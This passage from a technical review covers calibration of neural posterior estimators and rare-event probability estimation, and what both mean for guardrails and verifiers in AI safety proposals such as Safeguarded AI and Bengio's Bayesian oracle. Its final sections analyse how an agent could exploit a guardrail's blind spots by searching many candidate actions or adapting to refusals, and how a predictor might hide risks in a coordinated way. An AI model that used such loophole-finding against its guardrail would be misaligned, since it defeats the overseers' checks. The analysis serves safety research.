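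They tested seven methods: posterior estimation, ratio estimation, three sequential methods that train in rounds for one observed data set, and two forms of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the hidden values whose simulated data resemble the observed data. The seven benchmarks included models of an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. The number of simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072.

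Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark. The problem tended to be worse with few simulations and with methods that handle one data set at a time, but running many simulations didn't guarantee conservative results. Hermans and colleagues suggest that sequential methods can reinforce their own errors. If one round wrongly excludes some values, the next round runs few simulations there, leaving little data to correct the error.

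Checking methods that handle one data set at a time also takes much more computation. Hermans and colleagues had to repeat the whole procedure for 300 data sets, which took about 2,800 processor-days per method, compared with 200 for networks that work on any data set.

Expected coverage also depends on the scale of measurement. In Delaunoy's example, θ follows a standard normal distribution, and its 95 per cent region runs from about −1.95 to 1.95. The smallest 95 per cent region for e^θ runs from 0.03 to 5.23, which corresponds to θ between about −3.5 and 1.65. An estimator can therefore be conservative on one scale and overconfident on the other.

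### How current methods perform

Results from 2026 are better but mixed. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) tested a recent type of network trained on 30,000 simulations per task. The network was well calibrated on most tasks but clearly overconfident on one where it also had to model 92 irrelevant noise values. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a network trained on 5,000 simulations of an oscillator was only mildly overconfident, but the 200 test cases measure 95 per cent coverage only to within about 3 percentage points. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) still describes such models as generally susceptible to overconfidence and recalibrates its own after training.

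An estimator can also have good coverage because it has learned very little. In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on a model of human decisions. They trained each method on about 26 million simulated participants. Direct estimation uses one network for the whole data set, compositional estimation combines results for groups of five participants, and their own semi-amortised method uses a network inside a Markov chain. The table covers 100 test data sets and the means and variances of six quantities. Always returning the prior mean would give an error of about 1.

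| Method | Coverage of 95 per cent intervals | Error in the six variances |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94 to 99 per cent | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Compositional | 40 to 87 per cent | 0.55 to 1.02 |
| Semi-amortised | 77 to 95 per cent | 0.14 to 0.82 |

Direct estimation has the best coverage, but Stevenson and colleagues attribute this mostly to posteriors that stay close to the prior. Such posteriors can pass calibration checks without using the data.

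### Making the network more cautious

The simplest remedy is an *ensemble*, which averages the posteriors of several separately trained networks. If two networks return bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 units apart, their average has a variance of 2 instead of 1. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the networks share. Hermans and colleagues found that ensembles of five had higher coverage than the average single network, though some were still overconfident.

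Delaunoy and colleagues developed *balancing*, which adds a penalty to the training loss. In ratio estimation, a perfect classifier's average output d over real pairs and its average over shuffled pairs add up to 1. The penalty is usually 100 times the squared difference between the trained classifier's sum and 1. Delaunoy and colleagues prove that a classifier whose sum is 1 tends, on average, to be less confident than the perfect one.

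On six benchmarks, balanced ratio estimation was conservative at every number of simulations from 1,024 to 131,072, while ordinary ratio estimation was often overconfident. The balanced posteriors were less informative when simulations were few, but the gap shrank as simulations increased. When the balancing penalty was too strong, the network returned the prior. Delaunoy and colleagues later extended balancing to posterior estimation. It worked on most benchmarks, but every method remained overconfident on the one whose posterior has two separate crescents.

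Balancing can't guarantee caution on a particular data set because errors on different data sets can offset each other. In the alarm case, the correct probability of a fault is 0.64 after an alarm and 0.023 without one. A network that gives 0.695 and 0.05 instead is almost exactly balanced, but it is overconfident when the alarm sounds.

When each simulation takes a lot of computation, Delaunoy recommends *Bayesian neural networks*. These average the predictions from many possible settings of the network's weights, counting each setting in proportion to its plausibility given the training data. Delaunoy and colleagues chose the prior on the weights so that, before training, this average matches the simulator's own prior, which is calibrated. Even with about ten simulations, the results were conservative or only slightly overconfident.

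In a cosmology problem where each simulation takes around 800 processor-hours, a single network trained on few simulations could be overconfident, while a Bayesian neural network was conservative. But Bayesian networks can need orders of magnitude more simulations to give equally informative posteriors. Delaunoy and colleagues also approximated the posterior over the network's weights by factorised variational inference, which often understates uncertainty.

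In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) instead minimise the worst loss over all data distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the simulated one. This consistently improved coverage on their benchmarks. But Delaunoy reports that most applied papers that find overconfidence don't change their algorithms to address it.

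### What conformal recalibration guarantees

*Conformal recalibration* leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the size of its regions. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, set out the basic procedure, which for a 90 per cent region might go as follows:

1. Simulate 999 new pairs that played no part in training.
2. Give each true value a score, such as minus the density that the network assigns to it, so that surprising values score high.
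3. Find the 900th lowest score.
4. For the observed data, include every hidden value whose score is no higher than that.

If the observed data and their true parameter value come from the same prior and simulator, their score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is among the lowest 900 with probability 0.9, however bad the network is. This is the only finite-sample guarantee Delaunoy found among the methods the thesis discusses.

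The probability of 0.9 is an average over hidden values, data sets and calibration pairs. For a given set of 999 calibration pairs, the average coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent. The guarantee doesn't imply that the region for the observed data has a posterior probability of 0.9, and it doesn't bound the error in the probability of any other event.

Suppose 90 per cent of data sets are precise, with a posterior standard deviation of 1, and the rest are noisy, with a standard deviation of 5. A network centres every posterior correctly but always reports a standard deviation of 1. Its 90 per cent intervals contain the true value 90 per cent of the time for precise data and 26 per cent of the time for noisy data, an average of about 84 per cent. Conformal recalibration widens every interval from ±1.64 to about ±2.1. This raises average coverage to 90 per cent, but coverage is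 96 per cent for precise data and only 33 per cent for noisy data.

A user who knew about the two groups could calibrate each separately and get intervals of ±1.64 and ±8.2. A method by Cabezas and colleagues forms such groups automatically and guarantees the chosen coverage within each, though coverage can still vary between data sets in the same group. They explain that without strong assumptions, no method can guarantee the right coverage for every data set unless its regions are too large to be useful.

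A region with correct coverage can also miss a mode. If every simulated data set had the posterior of the two-mode example and the network always returned N(0,1), the recalibrated 90 per cent region would run from −1.69 to 1.69. It would have the correct coverage but give no sign of the mode at 20. With enough calibration pairs, a 99.9 per cent region would run from about −21.3 to 21.3, which would show that something was wrong.

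### Data unlike any simulation

Real data can fall outside the range of the simulations, where the training loss barely constrains the network's output. Suppose the hidden quantity has a standard normal prior and the measurement adds standard normal noise. The largest of 100,000 simulated measurements would be around 6 in absolute value. If the real measurement is 20, the exact posterior has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.71. A network whose output levelled off beyond the training data would return a mean of about 3, which is about ten posterior standard deviations too low.

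This error would barely affect the training loss or expected coverage, because the model almost never generates such data. The conformal guarantee wouldn't apply, since it assumes that the observed data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A measurement of 20 also suggests that the model is misspecified, which is a separate problem. Amortised predictors proposed for AI safety would be vulnerable to the same kind of error in situations unlike their training data.

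### Networks inside a Markov chain

The semi-amortised method by Stevenson and colleagues divides a large model's hidden quantities into blocks. In each *sweep*, a Markov chain updates every block in turn, using trained networks for the updates that would otherwise take too much computation. The chain uses the networks' draws without an accept/reject test, so the networks' errors can build up.

For the observed data, let D be the sum of the KL divergences from the exact updates to the networks' updates, averaged over the exact posterior. Stevenson and colleagues prove that if the chain starts from the exact posterior, the total variation distance after t sweeps is at most

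the smaller of 1 and √(tD/2).

The proof compares this chain with one that makes exact updates. The exact chain keeps the posterior unchanged, so each sweep adds D to the KL divergence between the histories of the two chains. The divergence between their final states can't exceed this total, and Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a bound on the total variation distance. If D is 0.0002, the bound is 0.01 after one sweep and 0.1 after 100, but by 10,000 sweeps it reaches 1 and gives no information.

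Users can't normally compute D, because it is an average over the exact posterior. A small training loss doesn't ensure a small D, since the posterior for the observed data may be concentrated where the networks are least accurate.

Even a small D doesn't ensure that the chain settles near the posterior. Stevenson and colleagues prove this with a model of two yes-or-no quantities, A and B. One version has these posterior probabilities:

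| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 98.04 per cent | 0.98 per cent |
| A = 1 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.98 per cent |

The network updates A, and the update of B is exact. When B is 0, the network is also exact. When B is 1, the network should pick A = 1 half the time, but it does so 99.99 per cent of the time. Because B is rarely 1 under the posterior, D is only 0.077.

An exact chain would leave B = 1 after about two sweeps. With the network, A is almost always 1 when B is 1, which keeps B at 1, so the chain stays there for about 5,000 sweeps on average. In the long run, it spends 98 per cent of its time at B = 1, although the posterior probability of B = 1 is only 2 per cent. In a more extreme version, D falls to 0.012, and the chain spends 99.8 per cent of its time in a state with a posterior probability of 0.2 per cent. Several long chains would all give the same wrong answer, so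 R-hat wouldn't reveal the error.

The method did much better on real data, where Stevenson and colleagues compared it with established samplers. In a model of school mathematics results with 21,757 parameters, a classifier trained to tell the method's draws from an established sampler's was right 51 per cent of the time for the main parameters, barely better than guessing, and 76 per cent of the time for all the parameters together. In a model of bicycle hire at 200 stations, the figures were 62 and 100 per cent. Stevenson and colleagues found that longer training can reduce such errors, but running the chain for longer does not remove them.

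## Does an accurate posterior give accurate probabilities of rare events?

An approximate posterior can be close to the true one by most of the measures used so far and still understate the probability of a rare event by a factor of twenty, or set it to zero. The usual error bounds limit the difference between the true and computed probabilities, but for a risk of one in a million the user needs to know their ratio. Some sampling methods can estimate such small probabilities with a manageable number of draws, but they can miss one of the ways the event happens, much as a Markov chain can miss a mode.

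### Absolute and relative error

The *absolute error* of a computed probability is its difference from the true one, and the *relative error* is that difference divided by the true probability. Total variation distance limits only the absolute error. In the two-mode example, that distance is 0.01, yet the probability of harm is practically zero under N(0,1) when the true probability is 1 per cent. A proved bound of 0.01 on the distance may be good enough for estimating an average, but for a risk of one in a million it shows only that the risk is below about 1 per cent.

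An approximation can have large relative errors even when it misses no mode. Suppose the true posterior is N(0,1) and the approximation is a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9. The total variation distance is 0.05, and the KL divergence is about 0.01 in either direction.

| Event | True probability | Computed probability | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
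| Above 1 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 1.2 |
| Above 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00043 | 3.1 |
| Above 5 | 2.9 × 10^-7 | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 21 |
| Above 7 | 1.3 × 10^-12 | 3.7 × 10^-15 | 350 |

An approximation with a standard deviation of 1.1 has nearly the same total variation distance, 0.046, but it overstates the probability of exceeding 5 about tenfold. Overstating is the better error for a safety decision. The true density is also never more than 1.1 times the approximate one, so the true probability of any event is guaranteed to be at most 1.1 times the computed one. With a standard deviation of 0.9, no such bound exists, because the ratio of the true density to the approximate one grows without limit in the tails.

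A bound on χ², the variance of the importance weight, gives a weaker guarantee that the true probability is at most √((1 + χ²) × computed probability). For the narrow approximation and the event "above 5", this upper limit is 0.00012, which is valid but about 400 times the true probability.

Small probabilities come up often in models with many observed variables. *SPPL* (2020), which presents a programming language for exact inference, notes that the probability of a combination of values falls exponentially with the number of observed variables, and that small errors can grow when users divide one probability by another. Suppose two events have true probabilities of 2 and 4 in a million, and a user estimates them as 1 and 6 in a million. If the first event can happen only when the second does, its probability given the second is 0.5, but the estimates give 0.17. On a standard Bayesian network,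 the language computed rare probabilities exactly in under 2 milliseconds, while a sampler that counted occurrences approached them gradually.

### Tail errors in fitted posteriors

Variational fits can give wrong probabilities for even fairly common tail events. In *Variational inference via radial transport*, Ghafourpour, Chewi and colleagues (2026) fitted a bell curve with a full covariance matrix to Neal's funnel, a standard test distribution. In the funnel, one variable, z, is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and sets the spread of 25 others. The true probability that z is more than 2 from zero is 0.317, but the fit gave 0. It also gave an average z² of 0.27 instead of 4.

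The remedy from Ghafourpour and colleagues keeps the centre and covariance of the bell curve but learns how quickly the density should fall with distance from the centre. This raised the estimated tail probability to 0.214 with little extra computation, but this is still a third too low. They prove that their algorithm converges to the best fit of this form if the posterior is smooth and strongly log-concave. The funnel doesn't meet that condition, and even the best fit can have the wrong tails.

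### How many draws does a rare event take?

Suppose a user has n independent draws from the exact posterior and the event occurs in none of them. If the event had probability p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, so the 95 per cent upper limit on p is about 3/n. Showing at this level that a risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws in which the event never occurs.

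*Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (Guyader and Touchette, 2020) gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np) when N independent draws are used to estimate the probability p of a rare event. Reducing that error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100/p draws, or 100 million for a risk of one in a million.

Correlated draws invalidate both rules. Suppose a Markov chain enters the region of harm once in 100,000 steps on average and stays for 100 steps each time. The true probability of harm is then 0.001. A run of 10,000 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of never entering the region, in which case the user would calculate an upper limit of 0.0003. A limit that should hold in 95 per cent of runs would fail in about 90 per cent of them. Replacing n with the effective sample size would repair the rule in principle, but nobody can estimate the correlation between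 occurrences of an event from a run in which it never occurred.

Taking more draws from a biased sampler gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. A hundred billion draws from the bell curve with standard deviation 0.9 would estimate its probability of exceeding 5 to within about 3 per cent, but that probability is 21 times lower than the true one.

Both problems arise in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses Markov chains to estimate how often a language model produces completions with extreme values of some measured property. In the tails, its confidence intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from ordinary sampling, but the paper warns that their coverage should be interpreted with care. A test of how far the estimates moved when the number of steps was doubled suggested that running longer chains would reduce the error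 more than running more chains, because extra chains reduce random variation but not the bias from chains that are too short.

### Tail effective sample size

R-hat for a posterior mean reveals little about the tails, so Vehtari and colleagues propose a separate diagnostic:

1. Find the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5 per cent of the draws.
2. For each cut-off, replace every draw with 1 if it is at or below the cut-off and 0 otherwise.
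3. Calculate the effective sample size of each series of ones and zeros, and report the smaller result.

This *tail effective sample size* helps users judge the estimated ends of a 90 per cent interval, but it carries no guarantee for a finite run, and one-in-a-million events are far too rare for it to assess. Among 4,000 independent draws from N(0,1), about 200 lie beyond each end of the interval, but there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that any exceeds 5. The check would also pass independent draws from the wrong distribution, such as a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.9.

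Vehtari and colleagues suggest fitting an extreme-value model to estimate quantiles further into the tail. Such a model extends the trend in the observed tail, so it would not reveal a separate mode.

### Tilting the proposal towards the event

Importance sampling can make a rare event common and then correct for having done so. *Exponential tilting* multiplies the density by e^(kx) and rescales it, which for N(0,1) simply moves the centre to k. To estimate the probability that a draw from N(0,1) exceeds 5:

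1. Draw x from N(5,1).
2. Calculate the importance weight, e^(12.5 − 5x).
3. Average the weights, counting every draw below 5 as zero.

About half the draws now exceed 5, and a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 570 draws instead of 350 million. The same accuracy would take about 4,000 draws if the proposal were centred at 7, and about 6,000 if it were centred at 3. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) analyses the last case, where the tilt is too weak. With a real posterior, the user must also estimate Z, and any error in Z carries over to the answer.

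Guyader and Touchette credit Bucklew and Sadowsky with most of the theory. The theory covers sequences of ever rarer events, such as the average of n normal draws exceeding 1 as n grows. Plain sampling needs exponentially more draws as n increases. The right tilt avoids this growth if the event has a *dominating point*. This essentially requires the event to be a convex region and the exponential rate at which probabilities fall to be a convex function. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't give a sufficient number of draws for a particular event.

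An event made up of two separate regions isn't convex. Suppose harm occurs above 5 or below −4, but the user knows only about the region above 5 and so samples from N(5,1). Those draws fall below −4 about once in 10^19, so every feasible run gives an estimate near 2.9 × 10^-7, with a small standard error. The true probability is 3.2 × 10^-5, about 110 times higher. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a draw below −4 would have a weight of at least 10^14.

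The overlooked route can make the method inefficient even when it is the less likely one. Guyader and Touchette discuss an example in which the event is that the average of n normal draws is above 1 or below −b, and the proposal is centred at 1. For any b between 1 and 3, the probability of an average below −b becomes negligible compared with that of an average above 1 as n grows, but the rare samples that fall below −b have weights large enough to make the method inefficient.

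Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, found cases in which the variance increases as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In each case the event can happen in more than one way, and they fix the problem by giving explicit weight to the less likely routes. In the example with harm above 5 or below −4, drawing half the points from N(5,1) and half from N(−4,1) gives a relative error of 10 per cent with about 1,000 draws, but the user has to know both routes to do this.

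### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods need only a score for how close each point is to the event. *Subset simulation*, which engineers use to estimate failure probabilities, works as follows:

1. Draw N points from the original distribution and score them.
2. Keep the best tenth, and use the worst score among them as a threshold.
3. Run Markov chains from the kept points, rejecting any move that falls short of the threshold, until there are N points again.
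4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the points lie in the event. Multiply that final fraction by 1/10 for each threshold used.

A one-in-a-million event takes six stages. If the points within each stage were independent, 5,400 points per stage would give a relative error of 10 per cent, or about 32,000 draws in total instead of 100 million. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) tested the method on a simple failure region bounded by a flat surface and found it fairly accurate and far more efficient than plain sampling.

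*Adaptive multilevel splitting* applies the same idea to whole simulated histories, such as a molecule moving between two stable shapes. It discards the histories that made the least progress and replaces each with a copy of a more successful one, up to the point where the discarded history stalled. It then continues the copy with new random numbers. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the estimate is correct on average if this resampling is exact. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015), Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues extended the proof to any Markov chain, measure of progress and number of histories.

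An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in almost every run. The 2015 paper considers a particle that can pass from one valley to another through an upper or a lower channel. At one temperature, the probability of crossing before falling back is about 3.2 × 10^-10, about 70 per cent of it through the upper channel. When progress was measured by the particle's horizontal position, 98 per cent of the successful runs used only the lower channel and gave an average estimate of 1.0 × 10^-10. Only 0.05 per cent used the upper channel alone, and their average estimate was 10,000 times higher. A user who made 100 runs would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing no upper-channel-only runs, and would typically get an estimate less than a third of the true value.

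The estimate is unbiased for every measure of progress, so a user can compare results from several measures. Switching to distance from the starting point made the estimates much steadier in this test. But at a lower temperature, confidence intervals from three measures still disagreed after six million runs. According to the paper, it is impossible to decide in advance whether the number of runs is large enough.

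Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, show a similar problem with subset simulation. Their system fails if one normal quantity exceeds 4 or another exceeds 5, and these two routes to failure have the same probabilities as those in the tilting example. Near the centre, the score improves faster towards the less likely route. In a typical run with 500 points per stage, all the points moved that way from the second stage onwards and missed the more likely route. Over 10,000 runs, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 80.

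The proposed remedy divides the space into sectors by direction and gives each sector its own threshold, so that no sector empties. With two sectors, the typical error fell to a factor of about 3 under one division but stayed near 80 under another, which put the main route and half of the less likely one in the same sector. The user has to choose the sectors before knowing where the routes are.

### Two kinds of rarity

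An event can have a one-in-a-million probability in two ways. It may be rare under every plausible hypothesis, as when a sound bolt snaps. Or it may be almost certain under a hypothesis whose posterior probability is one in a million, such as that the bolt has a hidden crack.

For the sound bolt, a rough posterior is often enough. Suppose the probability of snapping is between 0.5 and 2 in a million for every possible value of the hidden quantities. If the approximate posterior is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the exact one, the error in the average probability is at most 0.01 times the range of 1.5 in a million, a relative error of at most 3 per cent. Tilting and splitting are well suited to the remaining task of estimating the probability of snapping for given hidden values. For some discrete programs, Zaiser and colleagues can also prove that the probability of a count n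 eventually falls at least as fast as c^n, for a computed c below 1.

For the cracked bolt, simulating more sound bolts doesn't help, because the answer depends on the posterior weight of the crack. The two-mode example has the same problem, with a weight of 1 per cent. The user needs a method that finds these hypotheses and weights them correctly, such as tempering or sequential Monte Carlo from a wide starting distribution, or one that bounds their weight, like GuBPI or a certified counter. Tilting and splitting can also help, but only if the user applies them to the hidden quantities as well as the simulated outcomes.

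A user who can name the hypothesis can bound its posterior probability, which is at most its prior probability times its highest possible likelihood, divided by Z. Suppose the alarm case includes a third possibility, sabotage, with a prior probability of one in a million. The likelihood of an alarm can't exceed 1 and Z is about 0.125, so the posterior probability of sabotage is at most about 8 in a million. When Z is unknown, the user can replace it with a lower bound from importance sampling, and the result then holds with the confidence stated for that lower bound.

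The same limit applies to a whole region that no sampler has visited, if the user can prove a maximum for the likelihood there. The limit weakens as data accumulate, because Z shrinks. After 20 yes-or-no readings, each with about even odds under the model, Z would be around one in a million. The limit on sabotage would then be about 1, unless the user could prove that the readings would be unlikely under sabotage.

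## What can a safety claim say when it rests on uncertified inference?

A safety check on an AI system can be rigorous at every step and still approve a dangerous action if the posterior it starts from leaves out the hypothesis under which that action does harm. Developers without a certified error bound can still make useful claims, but they have to state what they assume about the part of the posterior that their software may have missed. Every way of doing this has a drawback, usually that it requires extra computation or rejects safe actions.

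### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification under the world model. For a self-driving car, these might be a probabilistic program that describes traffic, a limit on the probability of a collision, and software that proves the controller stays within that limit.

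They rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 3 | Tests, from improvised to standardised to randomised |
| 4 and 5 | An automated search for inputs that make the system fail |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that converges with unlimited computation |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with a search that uses the system's internal states |
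| 8 | Convergence with a known shortfall after finite computation |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires level 8, 9 or 10 on its verification scale for strong guarantees. An ordinary Markov chain reaches only level 6. A chain on a strongly log-concave posterior with known constants could reach level 8, and GuBPI's interval bounds fit level 9. But the paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI also admits asymptotic guarantees, so a system could qualify even if its chain would need a million years to find a second mode.

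The same problem can arise before verification begins. Where engineers can't write a world model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues hope to learn a distribution over world models by approximate Bayesian inference. Besides sequential Monte Carlo, they suggest generative flow networks, which are neural networks trained to sample whole theories in proportion to their posterior probability. They expect longer training to bring the network closer to the true posterior. They also suggest estimating its remaining error by sampling, but that estimate could miss the same theories the network misses.

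Suppose that in the two-mode example, a proposed action causes harm with probability 0.0001 if the hidden quantity is near 0 and 0.9 if it is near 20. Under the exact posterior, the probability of harm is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.009. If the learned world model is N(0,1), even a level 10 verifier would correctly prove that the probability of harm under that model is 0.0001.

### ARIA's change of course

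The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed around these ideas. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a phase of specialised machine-learning research because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million set aside for that research into tools for formal verification. Ammann also judges that timely international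 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as energy grids and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

None of these documents attributes the new focus to the difficulty of Bayesian inference. But the new focus largely avoids that difficulty, because a proof that a program meets its specification on every permitted input doesn't require a posterior. Inference will matter again if the programme moves into areas such as epidemiology or clinical trials, which Ammann lists among possible later applications.

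### The most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the probability that a single proposed action does harm. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The others can outvote that member, but the highest risk estimate on the committee is never lower than that member's. Their bound is therefore the highest harm probability among all theories with enough posterior weight.

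The proof assumes that the correct theory is on the list and has some prior probability P:

1. As data arrive, 1 divided by the correct theory's posterior probability never rises on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/(δP) is therefore at most δ.
2. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the correct theory's posterior probability never falls below δP.
3. Choose a number α below δP and rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, this always keeps the correct theory.
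4. The highest harm probability among the theories kept is then at least as high as the correct one.

If P is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.005. In the two-mode example, each mode can be treated as a theory. The smaller one has 1 per cent of the total, so the user keeps it, and the bound on harm is 0.9. A simpler version of the bound skips the ranking and divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability, here 0.009, by δP. The result is 1.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

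For independent observations, the user can instead find the theory with the largest product and use its harm probability as the limit, which also gives 0.9 here. Bengio and colleagues prove that this limit is valid after enough observations, but their theorem doesn't give the number.

They tested these rules on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The reward is the number of those features the arm has, plus normal noise. If the reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion is above a threshold.

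Over 10,000 episodes, the ranked bound with α near 0 blocked almost everything, which kept both explosions and reward low, while with α near 1 it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as a guardrail based on the ordinary posterior average. The 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at first, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. Even a guardrail that knew the correct list allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1, because taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times leads to an explosion 93 per cent of the time.

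A computer can go through 1,024 theories one by one, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when inference is approximate. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem and warn that the set of plausible theories is much harder to approximate than the posterior itself.

### The bound after a failed run

In the two-mode example, a sampler that has found only the mode near 0 gives these results:

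| | Average harm probability | Highest among plausible theories |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Failed sampler | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With a limit of one in a thousand, both measures would block the action if computed from the exact posterior and allow it if computed from the failed sampler's output. The cautious rule gives no protection because it uses the most pessimistic theory on a list that omits the one under which the action is dangerous.

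A certified total variation distance of 0.01 would limit the average to at most 0.0101. The cautious bound could still fail, because a missed theory could have a posterior probability of up to 0.01, enough to belong on the list, and a harm probability of up to 1. Ruling that out would require a certified distance smaller than α.

### LawZero's argument

LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, has since published a longer safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The network's training data separate facts, such as measurements, from records that somebody made a claim. A guardrail can use the network to estimate how much an action or answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and block anything that raises it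 too much.

If the network's estimate is within 0.0005 of the exact posterior probability, and the limit on that probability is 0.001, the guardrail can safely approve an action whenever the estimate is below 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues conclude that such statements about confidence reduce to bounding the network's error, which they describe as "controlled by compute". But they leave measuring this error to future work, and their safety argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

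They also answer the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. They worry most about a network that hides risks in a coordinated way, as if it had a goal of its own. The network's training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, so limited computation makes it less accurate but doesn't by itself create an incentive to steer events.

Many harmful plans would also need a long series of errors in the same direction. In one of their examples, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each. Suppose one in a hundred networks with similar training loss makes any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, only a fraction 10^-20,000 of the networks would make all 10,000. Their theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous network. The bound is the largest fraction of dangerous networks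 at any level of loss before training, multiplied by a factor for how much training could increase that fraction.

This is a good reason to doubt that approximation error alone would produce a network that schemes, and it doesn't require a certified posterior. The argument is weaker when the network misses a hypothesis, because one omission can cause all 10,000 errors. If every critical reply is dangerous only when the same hidden fact is true, a network that has wrongly dismissed that fact will approve them all. The fraction of dangerous networks could then be one in a hundred instead of 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is illustrative. They acknowledge that neither quantity in the bound can be computed directly in practice.

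On accuracy, they reply that guarantees in learning theory are usually asymptotic, and that a guardrail can use wide margins and abstain when the error may be large. The network can also improve an answer by averaging over relevant hidden statements proposed by a second trained model, the *Explainer*. In the two-mode example, this would correct the answer if the Explainer proposed that the quantity is near 20, but otherwise the average would stay at 0.0001.

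### Can the developer know the margin?

Measuring the error margin directly would require the exact posterior, but the network could estimate its own error instead. For example, a developer could ask it whether the exact posterior probability of harm is below 0.001. That question has a definite answer, so any uncertainty in the reply would reflect limited computation. The developer could check such replies on models small enough for exact inference. But good calibration on small models wouldn't establish the error for a particular question about a large one, and trained estimators are often overconfident.

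The training loss would help somewhat if a developer could compute it. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only when the network matches the posterior exactly, so its value would measure the average remaining error. They also require safety questions to carry a reasonable share of the weight. If that share is a tenth and the total loss is 0.001, the average loss on safety questions is at most 0.01, but one safety question in a thousand could still have a loss of 10.

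In claiming accuracy, they assume that large errors become rare among the questions that arise in use. They accept that the network may still be overconfident on some rare questions after any finite amount of training. This overconfidence matters more when an agent picks the questions by proposing actions for the guardrail to assess.

Suppose one in a million possible actions is harmful but wrongly approved by the guardrail, and these actions look the most rewarding to the agent. An agent that proposes a single random action has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing one of them. If it instead generates a million random candidates and takes the most rewarding one that the guardrail approves, the chance is 63 per cent.

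The developer can limit this effect by limiting the search. With 100 candidates drawn from the guardrail's test distribution, the chance is at most one in 10,000. That calculation fails if the agent learns from refusals and adapts its proposals. Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator, and the 2026 argument does not cover adversarial questions.

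### Error budgets

An *error budget* divides the risk that a claim permits among the things that could be wrong. If the limit is 0.001 and the estimated risk is 0.0001, that leaves 0.0009 for errors in inference, random sampling and the world model. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites stricter limits of 10^-4 failures per item for robots that handle objects and 10^-9 per flight hour for aircraft. A certified total variation distance of 0.01 is ten million times too large for the aircraft limit.

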